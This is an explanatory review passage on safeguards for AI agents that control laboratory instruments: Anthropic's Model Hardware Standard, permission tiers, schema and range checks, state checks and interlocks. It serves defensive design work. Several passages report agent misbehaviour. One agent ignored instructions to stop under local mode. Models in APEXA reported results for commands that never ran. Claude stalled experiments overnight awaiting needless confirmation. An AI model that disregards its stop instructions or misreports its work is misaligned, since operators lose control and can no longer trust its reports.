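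The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that a file limiting how fast an AI may move a robot arm performs a safety function. It concludes that whoever writes the file may have produced a regulated safety component, and that for high-risk categories the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity will no longer be enough. The claim about safety components is plausible, since the regulation counts software as one if its failure would endanger people. The claim about declarations seems too broad. The regulation requires an outside assessor for safety functions that rely on machine learning and whose behaviour evolves, and a fixed speed limit does not evolve, even if the program it restrains does.

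A laboratory can also become a machine's legal manufacturer if it changes the machine, physically or digitally, in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard requiring new protection. Using an official interface within its documented limits is less likely to count as such a change, because the original manufacturer did foresee that use. Offering an interface therefore shifts some responsibility back to the original manufacturer, which is perhaps the best legal reason for a cautious company not to offer one.

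### The Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for agents to operate physical equipment. The project began as a collaboration with Janelia. The standard works with any company's language model and any device that has a programming interface.

As Anthropic describes it, each device has a driver, software that translates between the device and everything else. The driver's simple commands are mainly "reads", which get a value such as the temperature, and "writes", which set one. The driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format so that agents and other devices can find it.

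An agent can't tell from commands alone that a robot arm is heavy, so the driver has tags in which the user describes the device in ordinary language. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what a program can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The agent reads the file and then operates the device through MCP, typed commands or programs it writes. Programs suit long or fast operations because the agent doesn't have to think between steps.

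This arrangement addresses the researchers' complaint fairly directly, since a laboratory could set a limit once for every program that uses the driver. But if a tag is wrong, because a user entered the wrong maximum or an agent misunderstood an answer in the interview, the driver will presumably enforce the wrong limit. Anthropic has not said publicly whether one limit can depend on another setting, as a safe tilt depends on the height of the stage.

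Manufacturers have started to take part, with varying commitment. Tecan is adding support for the standard to its liquid handlers, which are robots that measure and transfer small volumes of liquid. Universal Robots plans to add support to its robot arms, and Doosan Robotics is testing the standard on its own arms. QIAGEN has a working trial on a machine that purifies DNA and RNA, and Danaher, a large group of instrument companies, is still exploring the idea. MBF Bioscience is writing a driver for ScanImage, a program that runs laser-scanning light microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. Anthropic's list includes no manufacturers of electron microscopes or scanning probe microscopes.

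In *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026), Alek Kemeny of Anthropic said the company is helping manufacturers add the connection to existing products and build it into new ones. His colleague Jonah Cool said the aim was to spare scientists "vendor lock-in". Manufacturers have a commercial interest in keeping instruments closed, but Anthropic also has one in opening them, because it sells a model that would use these connections.

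### What the pilots found

The most detailed results come from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers from single atoms controlled by lasers. Each laser must hold its frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. Feedback locks it there, but a knock or a temperature change can break the lock. The laser may then settle at a wrong frequency and still look stable, so a recovery counts only if a separate instrument confirms the wavelength.

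QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the company gave this problem to Claude, Anthropic's model, on a test bench with about $700,000 of hardware. Claude proposed a recovery procedure, tried it on the laser, read the results and revised it. According to noze, four copies of the model divided the work, and the cycle ran hundreds of times overnight. QuEra then deliberately broke the lock in seven ways, a hundred times each.

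| Recovery method | Success rate | Time per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Not reported | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Earlier script, written by hand | 58% | About 150 seconds |
| Script developed by Claude | 99.3% (695 of 700) | 0.9 to about 14 seconds |

QuEra attributes all five failures to the same test-bench condition. In each case the script correctly did not report success, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. Over the weeks of the pilot, the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency by itself 43 times, and the script recovered it every time. Those faults are more realistic than the staged ones, but there were far fewer of them, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

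The 99.3% figure is for an ordinary script that people can read line by line, and no language model was running during the trials. It therefore shows that an agent with access to real hardware can write very good control software, but it is little evidence of how safely an agent controls an instrument from moment to moment.

A second experiment at QuEra is more relevant to that question because the agent stayed in control while tuning twelve feedback settings that affect one another. It tried about 12,500 combinations. When a combination broke the lock, the system detected the failure and reverted, and no combination made the laser jump to another frequency. The agent cut the frequency noise to a fifth of its previous level. The lock never dropped in a test of roughly 19 hours, whereas at the earlier rate of 1.6 drops an hour it would have dropped about 30 times. Measurements with a separate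 instrument also showed that the agent had removed a patch of noise that an experienced specialist had left behind.

These results are impressive, but a bad setting on a laser lock does little harm, because the lock breaks and the old setting is restored. Restoring the old setting does not repair a tip that has hit the surface.

The only published test of the safety limits themselves comes from Carnegie Mellon, where an agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robot arm. Noze lists the six faults that the researchers set up beforehand: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. Even if the six were a fair sample of possible faults, the system could miss up to about 39% of faults and still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of blocking all six. The researchers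 also chose the faults themselves, and faults that nobody thinks of are usually harder to block.

At Janelia, the biologist Virginie Ruetten used MHS on a light microscope that had needed seven manufacturers' programs, started in a fixed order. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an elmerdata.ai blog post written with AI assistance, cites her remark that the enforced limits stop an agent from turning up the laser and bleaching a sample. Of all the pilots, this is the closest to the electron microscope's problem of too much beam. However, it is a user's description, with no count of the commands the driver refused.

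The partners' accounts don't always agree with Anthropic's. As elmerdata.ai points out, Anthropic said four specialists spent several months on QuEra's earlier script, while QuEra said it took two to three weeks. In another pilot, at Tetsuwan Scientific, Anthropic said the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands to remove bubbles from a liquid. Tetsuwan added that a person carried the plate to the centrifuge and back. Neither difference undermines the laser results, but Anthropic's versions make QuEra's saving look larger and Tetsuwan's work look somewhat more automatic than the partners reported.

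### Limitations and outside criticism

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert supervision. At the drug company Genentech, bubbles in a protein solution caused an error in a liquid handler, which the agent mistook for a software problem. It tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Every command was presumably within the limits. The agent did better once a researcher explained the cause. At QuEra, noze reports, Claude also could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment. It tended to wait for confirmation before any step that seemed even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night.

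The division into reading and writing can also mislead. Elmerdata.ai points out that a "read" may start a measurement that uses up material or exposes a specimen. On an electron microscope, every request for an image exposes the specimen.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no details on how a device checks who is sending a command, how an owner restricts what different users may do, how anyone would detect a driver that an attacker had altered, how instruments are separated from the rest of the network, or how commands are recorded. An offline microscope is inconvenient for its users but hard for an intruder to reach. Connecting it to an agent removes that protection, which makes the manufacturers' caution about networks look more sensible.

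Outsiders can't yet check how well MHS handles any of this. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview and to publish safety findings with it. At the end of August, noze could find no official copy of the specification, no licence and no tests of whether a driver conforms.

### Older standards for laboratory equipment

Laboratories already had standards for connecting instruments. SiLA 2 dates from 2018 and is still under active development. Software can find a SiLA 2 instrument on the network and read a description of its commands. OPC UA LADS, from January 2024, extends a widely used industrial standard to laboratory and analytical devices. It includes details such as whether a device's calibration is up to date. The microscope manufacturer ZEISS names SiLA 2 among the standards relevant to laboratory automation.

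Both were designed for workflows that a person plans and software carries out. A SiLA 2 command can carry minimum and maximum values, and the standard has an optional function for locking a device to a single client. However, it has no way to mark a limit as a safety limit or to rate how dangerous a command is. Elmerdata.ai reports that developers of a rival protocol say SiLA 2 cannot express physical safety limits, reserve a device for one user or allow for an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict. The last criticism is fair, but the first two go too far, given the value limits and the locking function.

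The main new element in MHS is its device description, which is written for a language model and lists a device's physical peculiarities alongside its limits. This may well help an agent operate an instrument it has never used. But anyone can already read the SiLA 2 and LADS specifications and build on them, and no published trial has compared MHS with an older standard on the same instrument to see which stops more bad commands.

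## How can permissions be divided by risk?

Shared microscope facilities already divide access by risk, but their rules apply to people. At the University of Miami, users who complete mandatory training can run two of the electron microscopes by themselves, a Spectra 300 and a Talos F200C. Only staff may run the other three, a Glacios 2, a Krios G4 and an Aquilos 2. The staff-only machines work with frozen biological specimens, which a small handling mistake can ruin. That is a more likely reason for the split than price alone, since the Spectra 300 is a top-of-the-range instrument.

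When a facility gives a trained user access to a whole instrument, it relies on that user to know which menus to leave alone. Laboratories can't yet rely on machine-learning software in the same way, so they have to divide an instrument's functions into permission tiers, which are groups of operations that share one level of risk and one rule about who or what may use them. Kalinin and colleagues called for such tiers in 2021 but didn't say how to define them. Several laboratories have since defined their own.

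### Two schemes already in use

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the clearest schemes. An agent ran a magnetron sputtering system, which knocks atoms off a solid target and deposits them as a thin film. The agent wrote recipes for mirrors made of alternating ruthenium and carbon layers, each a few nanometres thick. It had access to the machine through 17 software tools, divided into three tiers.

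| Tier | Number of tools | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Inspecting the machine, its rules, its logs and its past runs |
| Recipe | 4 | Checking, uploading, starting and aborting a recipe |
| Manual | 1 | Commanding a device directly |

Each program connects with a digital key that sets its permission tier and includes everything in the tiers below. The control software checks every command against the key and blocks any from a higher tier before it reaches the hardware. The laboratory can also set a ceiling that lowers every key at once. The agent had a Recipe key, so it could switch on a power supply only as a step in a recipe. When something went wrong, it wrote short test recipes to find the fault. The restriction doesn't seem to have limited it much, since the layer spacing was within 0.8% of the target by the fifth run.

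The abort command's permission level is debatable, because a program with a Read key can monitor a run that is going wrong but can't stop it. The restriction has some justification on this machine, where an abort starts a full shutdown lasting about 30 seconds. On a microscope, stopping usually means lifting the tip or blanking the beam, which causes little disruption, so any program allowed to monitor a run should probably also be able to stop it.

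*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines permission tiers by how much a person supervises the agent. Its software, InstrMCP, connects agents to physics instruments. In "safe" mode, the agent can only read. In "unsafe" mode, it can change things, but a person must approve each action. In "dangerous" mode, the software approves everything automatically. The same approval window appears in unsafe mode whether the agent is trying to edit a note or sweep a magnet, and a person who sees it dozens of times a day may stop reading it. Cai and colleagues leave out the riskiest operations, such as warming and cooling a cryostat, because these would need protective hardware as well as approval.

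### Commands, settings and decisions

Commands are the easiest thing to classify because software can look up their names in a list. But the name is a poor guide to risk. On an STM, the same command sets the tip voltage for taking an image and for reshaping the tip. A scheme can classify settings instead, so that the voltage command belongs to a low tier up to some value and to a higher tier beyond it. It can also account for the instrument's state, because moving an AFM tip sideways is harmless when the tip is far above the specimen but risky when the two are touching.

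Slautin and colleagues divide up decisions. The agent in their PFM system can choose to measure at a point, record a new image or stop. For a measurement, it names a criterion, such as closeness to a boundary in the sample, and says whether it wants a high value, a low value or a varied selection. It never gives a coordinate. A fixed algorithm gives every pixel *x* of the image a score,

score(*x*) = D(*x*) V(*x*) P(*x*),

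where D measures how well the pixel fits the agent's request, V is low where scratches, particles or unstable contact would spoil a measurement, and P is a penalty for returning to the same place. At a pixel that the tip has already visited, P is 0.05, and it recovers over the next five pixels. The algorithm also rules out a border five pixels wide. The tip then goes to the pixel with the highest score.

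When the researchers recalculated the 13 measurement points without the map V, ten of them moved, and six landed on pixels that the map had marked as doubtful. The map mainly protected the quality of the data. V seems to come from the agent's analysis of the image, so the fixed algorithm would miss any particle the agent missed. The division therefore keeps garbled coordinates from reaching the motors but gives less protection against a misread image.

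*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice from the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. It recommends giving an agent one command that acquires images at given positions and handles the motors, shutters and detector readings automatically. Direct access to each device remains available for setup and diagnosis. A laboratory that follows this advice has fewer commands to classify, and the agent has fewer opportunities to combine them badly.

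### What makes an operation risky

Permissions can be divided first by whether anyone can undo the operation. A user can reset an image size in a second, but a scratched specimen is permanently damaged. Overwriting a calibration falls in between, since it breaks nothing and is easy to reverse if someone kept the old values.

Risk also depends on how severe the worst outcome is and how often it happens. If one operation in N causes damage that takes time T to repair, the average time lost per operation is T/N. Kalinin and colleagues estimate that changing an AFM probe in open air takes ten minutes, so if one approach in a hundred ends in a crash, the average loss is six seconds per approach. In ultrahigh vacuum, where a change might take three days, the average loss is 43 minutes. The same command from the same software can therefore belong in a low tier on one microscope and a high tier on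 another. Averages are a poor guide to injuries or a destroyed lens, because no laboratory runs enough experiments to average those out.

Designers may more easily overlook whether the software can detect what its command did. Penkov and colleagues' control software confirmed a command as soon as it accepted the request, so the confirmation did not show the command's effect. It once accepted a malformed command to a power supply, then discarded it without logging anything, so the sender believed the supply was on. Another time, the machine ran a complete recipe on an empty holder because it has no sensor for the specimen. An agent can correct a mistake it can detect, but an operation that can fail without leaving a trace belongs in a higher tier than its cost alone would suggest.

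Some operations should be off limits to an agent even though they can't damage anything. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that submits samples to an analytical instrument but can never approve its own series of experiments, delete records or alter the log of its actions. Any of these would make it harder for people to find out what the agent had done. Permission settings should also be off limits, because an agent that can change its own tier effectively has the permissions of every tier.

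### Why hiding a command is weaker than refusing it

For AILA, the AFM system used in the AFMBench tests, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) sorted everything in the microscope's documentation into general and critical operations, as they explain in the study's preprint, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*. General operations include imaging settings, tip control and the choice of scan area. Critical operations include laser alignment and the factory, piezo and thermal calibrations, where the researchers thought even a minor coding error could seriously damage the instrument. They gave the agent searchable sample code for the general operations and withheld the documentation for the critical ones. They also considered having a person review risky actions, but decided this would slow the experiments too much.

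The weakness is in the tool that executes the agent's code, which runs any Python program it receives. The paper describes no check for calls to critical functions. The other barrier is an instruction to the agent to adapt the sample code and "not write new code". Both barriers make a dangerous command less likely, but if the model writes one anyway, nothing in the software would stop it.

A model may also know a manufacturer's commands from its training, as GPT-4o seems to have in AILA's published logs. During the cantilever change that led to unrequested tip movements, GPT-4o requested the sample code and submitted a finished program in the same message at each step. If the log is complete, the model wrote each program before it could have read the sample. Its command for starting the scan also differs from the one in the documentation excerpt that Mandal and colleagues print, yet the program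 ran. These were all general operations, and the paper reports no case of AILA calling a critical one. But a model that can write working commands without reading the manual may well be able to write the withheld ones.

Mandal and colleagues tested the instructions by asking AILA to install extra software, and it declined. This is encouraging but is little evidence of how it would handle other requests. Newer models follow instructions better, but still not always. In the mirror project, which used Claude models from 2026, the control software refused three uploads because it was in local mode, which reserves control for the person at the machine. The agent's instructions told it to stop in that situation, but it did not follow them. It kept checking whether the mode had changed, which did no harm.

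Du and colleagues advise against relying on the agent for physical safety at all. They want limits built into the tools unless the firmware or control library already enforces them. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for X-ray beamlines, rejects unsafe commands whether they come from a language model, a person or another program. Treating all senders alike also catches human typing errors.

A list of forbidden operations won't block a dangerous one that its writer didn't think of. InstrMCP, for example, scans the agent's code for dangerous patterns, such as attempts to launch other programs, and allows everything else. Cai and colleagues concede that a determined sender could disguise such code, and they haven't tested the scanner against deliberate attacks. A deny-by-default rule refuses every operation not expressly allowed, so an oversight usually means that something useful doesn't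 work.

### Approving operations in advance

Denying actions by default is practical only if the list of allowed actions covers what researchers want to do, including things nobody has done before. *AEcroscopyWave* (Liu, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to AEcroscoPy, which lets an agent design new voltage signals for a scanning probe microscope, so a fixed list of experiments would defeat its purpose. A small program at each microscope collects jobs from a central server and runs only those that match a registered command such as move_tip, a multi-step workflow that people have already approved, or a custom script that a person has approved. Custom scripts must first run on a virtual microscope, but this test catches only errors in the code.

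The workflows are the best part of the design because someone reviews each one once, and the agent can then run it by name any number of times. This leaves reviewers more time for new scripts. The registered commands need more care. A reviewer who approves a command that uploads a voltage signal has not approved every signal it might carry, so the system also needs limits on the voltages themselves.

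In *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the engineer who writes each machine's driver decides which of its functions are public. The agent can call these functions by name from a catalogue, while unsafe internal operations stay private. An agent may help to improve a driver between experiments, but the new version takes effect only after a review and a restart. InstrMCP is more permissive and allows new tools to be added during a session, under the same consent rules as its other tools. PUDA's rule seems safer for expensive hardware, but it means waiting for an engineer whenever a command is missing.

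Laboratories have used PUDA for materials synthesis, sample handling and device measurements, but Ren and colleagues don't report how many bad commands it stopped. They say PUDA doesn't guarantee that every command is safe. A reviewed function can still do damage if the reviewer missed something.

*TEM Agent* (Wall, Pattison and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that divides access by subsystem, with separate servers for the microscope, the camera, the data catalogue and the supercomputer that processes the images. The instruments' login details stay on the control computers, and those for a user's data stay with the user, so someone who steals a user's password doesn't also obtain the instrument's. To take an image, the agent calls a function of about 35 lines that always carries out the same steps, and it writes no control code itself. Microscope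 managers can offer different functions to different users, so the facility's distinction between beginners and experts can also apply within a single instrument.

### Five tiers for an atomic force microscope

The table below applies the criteria to a whole instrument, which makes them easier to judge. It is an illustration, not a published standard, and it assumes an ordinary AFM in open air, imaging a fairly robust specimen.

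| Tier | Operations | Who may use them | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | View stored images, current settings and logs | Any program | Nothing moves |
| 2. Stop | End a scan, withdraw the tip | Any program that monitors the experiment | The usual cost is one lost image |
| 3. Image | Set the scan size, speed and feedback; approach; scan | Learning software, within operating limits | The likely damage is a blunt probe or a scratched patch |
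| 4. Change the conditions | Move to a distant area, apply voltage pulses, register a new probe, align the laser, calibrate the probe | Approved workflows, or software with a person's consent | Damage may go beyond the probe, or later readings may be wrong |
| 5. Calibrate the instrument | Change the piezo or factory calibration | Trained people only | An error affects every later user |

Reading covers only existing data. A request for a new image belongs in tier 3 because the tip must touch the specimen or come very close to it. Approaching the surface causes most crashes, but it is also in tier 3 because a new probe is quick to fit. In ultrahigh vacuum, approaching the surface would move to tier 4. Voltage pulses could move to a lower tier in a laboratory that does PFM every day and knows what its samples tolerate.

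Registering a new probe should require someone to confirm the probe by looking at it, even though registration only changes a software entry and takes a second to reverse. The microscope uses that entry to convert the cantilever's bending into a force, and the software usually can't detect which probe is installed. If the entry is wrong, the tip may press several times harder than the screen shows.

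The table is more permissive than AILA, which puts laser alignment and thermal calibration in the same class as factory calibration. Thermal calibration usually means calculating a cantilever's stiffness from its thermal vibration, and many users do it for every new probe. Some recent AFMs also align the laser with motors. An approved workflow could reasonably handle both tasks. Piezo calibration is riskier because it sets how far the scanner moves for each volt. A 5% error would make a 100-nanometre particle appear to be 95 or 105 nanometres wide, but the images would look normal and the next user might publish the result.

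A program can change tiers over time. Facilities train people before giving them more access, and *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) proposes that software pass tests on a simulated beamline before it may change anything on a real one.

### Safe commands in an unsafe order

The main objection to permission tiers is that a dangerous sequence can consist entirely of permitted commands. In AILA's cantilever case, the agent selected the new cantilever, approached the surface and started a scan. All three operations belonged to the general class, so AILA would have allowed them even if it had blocked every critical command. The five-tier table would have required a person's consent before the first step, because registering a new probe is in tier 4. With that consent, the agent could then have approached and scanned without asking again, because both operations are in tier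 3.

Nobody can review every sequence of commands beforehand, because twenty commands can form 3.2 million sequences of five, even before counting the values that go with them. Agents also don't reliably repeat the same actions. Wall and colleagues designed each tool so that misusing it would not damage the microscope, but the same request produced different sequences of actions on different attempts. Repeating a single command can also be dangerous. For example, a specimen may tolerate the electron dose from one image but be destroyed by the accumulated dose from fifty.

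One program might tilt the stage while another inserts a detector, each acting within its permission tier. Du and colleagues warn that parallel calls to real instruments can have unpredictable consequences. They recommend giving one agent exclusive control, which the operator can override at any time, and rejecting new commands to a busy device.

Several existing systems reduce the problem by controlling more than single commands. An AEcroscopyWave workflow fixes the order of its steps, so a reviewer can judge the sequence as a whole. A budget limits repetition. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* can't exceed an approved number of injections, and Slautin and colleagues capped their experiment at 25 decisions, of which the agent used 14. A rule can also depend on what happened earlier. For example, it can block an approach after a probe change until the detector shows a proper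 laser signal.

These measures address the objection fairly well for routine procedures. They are much less effective for a sequence that an agent has just invented, because no one has reviewed it and the rules may not cover it. Agents are more useful than scripts in large part because they can invent new sequences, so a laboratory that allows only approved workflows loses some of that benefit.

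## How are single commands checked, and what protects the hardware if the check fails?

A permission tier determines which operations a program may use, but the program can still request an absurd value for a permitted operation, such as an impossible stage tilt of 95 degrees instead of a routine 10. Laboratories therefore add command checks, which test each command before passing it to the instrument.

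### A request for 95 degrees

Dos Reis and Dravid used this same tilt to test NUANCE-MCP, their open-source server for controlling electron microscopes. They told an agent to tilt the stage to 95 degrees, and the agent called the tool set_stage_position with alpha_deg set to 95.0.

The server checks every call against a schema, which lists the name, type, unit and permitted range of each argument the tool accepts. It rejects any argument that is not listed. The permitted tilt runs from −80 to +80 degrees, so the server refused the agent's request for a tilt above 80 and returned a structured error that named the argument and the limit: "alpha_deg must be ≤ 80". The server contacts the adapter, the component that communicates with the manufacturer's software, only after a call has passed, so the bad tilt never reached the instrument layer. The agent reported the refusal to the operator and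 suggested a tilt within the range.

The check depends only on the call, so a persuasive argument for 95 degrees doesn't change the result. Other settings have similar limits. For example, an exposure must last between 0.001 and 60 seconds.

All 120 tests that need no hardware passed in about 18 seconds. In another 15 tests, a small language model on a local computer had to choose and order the tools, and 12 to 15 of these tests passed in each run. The failures occurred when the model put the steps in the wrong order, which a range check can't detect because each call may be acceptable on its own. All of these tests ran on a simulator. Dos Reis and Dravid have withheld their results from real microscopes under an intellectual-property disclosure, so outsiders can't judge how well the server works on hardware.

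They are careful to call the result "bounded execution" and not safety, because the 80-degree limit allows a tilt of 70 degrees, and many ordinary specimen holders would touch the lens well before that. A laboratory could enter a lower limit for its own holder, but would have to update it whenever the holder changed. The check also covers only one route to the microscope. The link to the manufacturer's software accepts commands from any program, so another program on the same computer could send the 95-degree command directly.

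### Steps, speeds and refusals

Some values are safe to reach gradually but not in one jump. pacsys' *MCP Server*, the documentation for a tool that connects agents to Fermilab's accelerator controls, describes limits on the size and speed of a change as well as on the value itself. If *x*₀ is the present value, *x* the requested value and *t* the time the change takes, the limits amount to

*x*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *x* ≤ *x*ₘₐₓ, |*x* − *x*₀| ≤ *s*, and |*x* − *x*₀| / *t* ≤ *r*,

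where *s* is the largest permitted step and *r* the highest permitted rate. In the sample configuration, one device has a range of 0 to 100 and a largest step of 5. An agent needs at least twenty commands to cross that range, which gives people and other software more time to notice a problem. Until someone lists the devices that an agent may change, the server denies all changes.

*The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026) applies similar limits to a light microscope that shows magnetic patterns and adds limits on waiting times and pulse lengths. Its agent operates the microscope by replaying recorded mouse clicks and keystrokes in the existing control program, so any limits in that program presumably still apply.

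When a value is out of range, the software can refuse it or replace it with the nearest permitted value. *From TANGO Devices to LLM Tools* (Bogani, 2026) describes replacement in automatic control loops at Elettra, a synchrotron in Trieste. Replacement is convenient when a program is tuning a power supply in small steps. But if a program asked a microscope stage with an 80-degree limit to tilt to 95 degrees, replacement would drive the stage to its limit, a position the program didn't request, so refusal seems the better default for anything that moves.

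*EAA* (2026), a system of agents for X-ray beamlines, rejects bad values and returns the error to the agent, which then revises its call. This works well as long as the limits include a safety margin, because an agent that learns the limit may well retry at exactly that value.

Writing the safety rules into the agent's instructions takes less programming than enforcing them in code, but it blocked fewer dangerous commands in one test. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave each of four language models 50 requests for dangerous moves on a simulated motor controller, such as running past a limit switch or ignoring all limits. When the rules were only in the instructions, 15 of the 200 attempts produced a dangerous command. Nine of those were single moves across more than half of a motor's travel. When five checks in the server's code enforced the rules, no dangerous command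 got through.

The 15 failures are more informative than the zero, because code that tests for a condition will nearly always catch it. Refusal was the right answer to all 50 requests, so a server that refused everything would have scored just as well. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the checks blocked a legitimate move, which a laboratory would want to know before relying on the checks.

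They also found that the service connecting the models to the tools sometimes dropped a call without reporting it. When asked to compare two calibrations, models then returned complete reports, including file sizes, for commands that had never run. APEXA now checks each reply against a record of executed commands. If the reply contains a call but nothing ran, APEXA makes the model try again and, after repeated failures, states that nothing was executed. These cases involved data analysis, but on an electron microscope the same fault could leave the beam on a specimen after an agent had reported switching it off.

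### Checking the state of the microscope

A value can be within range and still be wrong for the microscope's current state. The guardrails in NIMBUS mainly address this problem. Lim and colleagues tested NIMBUS on a JEOL microscope in Stuttgart and a Thermo Fisher Scientific microscope in Berkeley.

The operations that NIMBUS never performs include running vacuum cycles, changing the high voltage, operating the autoloader that swaps specimens, refilling the cold trap, overriding the beam shutter and inserting the X-ray detectors. It also never switches the instrument's mode during an acquisition. Lim and colleagues compiled this list while testing the software on different microscopes.

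Before other operations, NIMBUS reads the microscope's state. If a program requests a diffraction pattern while the microscope is in an imaging mode, NIMBUS rejects the request. The program has to request the mode switch separately, because if NIMBUS switched automatically, a command to record data would also change the microscope, perhaps without the programmer realising it. NIMBUS also rejects settings that the instrument can't apply, such as an unavailable probe size.

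Some checks run before the experiment starts. JEOL's programming interface can't report which model of microscope it is connected to, so someone has to specify the model when starting the server. NIMBUS compares the specified model with the type of electron gun it finds and does not connect if they don't match. It also checks which detectors are present, so an experiment that needs a missing detector stops at the beginning rather than halfway through.

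A state check is useful only if the state doesn't change before the command runs. NIMBUS therefore lets only one client control the microscope at a time and reports the instrument as busy to any others. Otherwise one user could move the stage during another user's tilt series. Du and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for accelerators, where special variables mark hardware that one automated process is changing and prevent another from starting. The NIMBUS lock presumably doesn't stop someone using the manufacturer's own program at the microscope.

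During an experiment, NIMBUS also keeps a list of cleanup steps, such as stopping a live scan or closing the data store, and carries them out whether the run finishes, fails or is interrupted. It attempts each step separately, so one failed step doesn't prevent the rest, and it still reports the original error. If the microscope stops responding, a time limit on the connection produces an error so that the software doesn't wait indefinitely. But the experiment runs on a separate workstation, and if that workstation loses power, the cleanup probably won't happen.

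One early precaution turned out to be pointless. Lim and colleagues had forbidden NIMBUS to insert or retract the main STEM imaging detector, because moving it carries some risk. But the camera at the bottom of the column can record a diffraction pattern only when that detector is out of the way, so the detector still had to be moved, and the ban only prevented this step from being automated. The ban on operating the beam blanker was worse, because it led to the images of pure noise that NIMBUS stored as real data.

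NIMBUS now performs both operations. Before an acquisition, it reads the blanker and unblanks the beam if necessary, then restores the original state afterwards. Lim and colleagues now aim to avoid any change to the instrument that NIMBUS "cannot see and record", rather than every operation that carries a risk.

This rule works very well for preventing misleading data, but it is less useful for preventing damage, because recording a collision between the stage and the lens doesn't undo the harm to the lens. In practice NIMBUS is stricter than the rule suggests, because it keeps its list of forbidden operations.

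The evidence for the guardrails comes mostly from practical use. On the JEOL microscope, NIMBUS recorded images, spectra and a diffraction pattern in 59 minutes, after a user had selected the regions of interest. An earlier version in Berkeley recorded 29 images without an operator while tilting the specimen from −70 to +70 degrees. A check that refused everything above 60 degrees would have blocked part of this legitimate experiment. Lim and colleagues did not test NIMBUS with an agent in control, and they do not report how many commands it refused.

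### Limits in the machine's own program

NUANCE-MCP and NIMBUS add checks above the manufacturer's software. In the sputtering system that Penkov and colleagues used to make X-ray mirrors, the checks are in the machine's own control program. The operator's buttons and the agent's calls follow the same path to the hardware, so an interlock that stops one also stops the other. While a recipe is running, the program accepts no manual device commands. A separate programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, runs the vacuum system, and the workstation can read the state of the vacuum but cannot change it.

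The disadvantage is that the program confirms a command before carrying it out, so an interlock's refusal may appear only in the event log afterwards, and the agent has to make a second call to find it. Even a second call can return misleading information. In one run, the power supplies delivered no voltage, but their readings were out of date, so the agent could not see that the plasma was missing.

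A lost connection creates a similar uncertainty, because the command may have run before the reply was lost. The agent's software automatically repeats only read requests, since repeating a command might, for example, toggle a valve twice.

The machine also had no safe way to pause. When a fault interrupted a recipe, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined what the machine should do while it waited. A dialog box could also stall an emergency shutdown until someone dismissed it, which could take hours overnight.

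Some errors passed every check, because the checks compare a command with a description of the machine and don't test whether the description is correct. Before the mirrors were made, Penkov found that the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the configuration file. The machine's emulator, a program that imitates it, used the same file, so a recipe could be correct for the emulator and wrong for the real machine. Later, a recipe that passed the checks without a warning produced mirrors whose layer spacing was 20% too large, because the recorded deposition rates were wrong.

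Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, and nobody has deliberately tried to break the software's protections. The paper discloses both facts and lists 16 defects found during the work, seven of them in the control program, its configuration or a local recipe. These disclosures make its account of the weaknesses fairly credible, but they don't replace an outside test.

### Controllers, switches and interlocks

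A command can also go to the wrong device. At a beamline in Berkeley, a scientist asked the agent in *Lightfall* to build a control panel for moving samples. The agent matched one of the named axes to the wrong motor and didn't mark the match as uncertain, but the scientist corrected it. A range check would have caught the mistake only if a requested position had been outside the wrong motor's range.

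The description of *Lightfall* states that the agent and its tools "are not part of the equipment- or personnel-safety envelope". It assigns the protection of equipment and people to the device controllers and to independent safety systems, but both have gaps.

| Protection | When it acts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Command check | Before the command reaches the instrument | Commands sent by another route |
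| Position limits in the controller | Before or during a move | An obstacle within the permitted travel |
| Limit switch | Near the end of the travel | An obstacle along the way |
| Mechanical stop | At the end of the travel | Damage before the end is reached |
| Interlock | When a sensor detects a dangerous state | Dangers for which it has no sensor |

Many accelerators and beamlines run on EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, a set of open software tools for controlling equipment. EPICS's *Motor Record and related software* describes a standard component that enforces a motor's position limits and displays the state of its limit switches. Laboratories usually set the software limits slightly inside the switch positions so that the motor stops before it reaches a switch.

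*Galil default parameters*, a guide from the British neutron source ISIS, follows this practice for instruments in normal use. During motor setup, however, the guide turns the limits off by setting them to more than two billion motor steps. If each step moves the stage a thousandth of a millimetre, that is about two kilometres. If someone forgets to enter the real limits afterwards, the check will still run but approve every move.

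A moving stage also needs room to stop. At a speed *v* and a constant deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2a),

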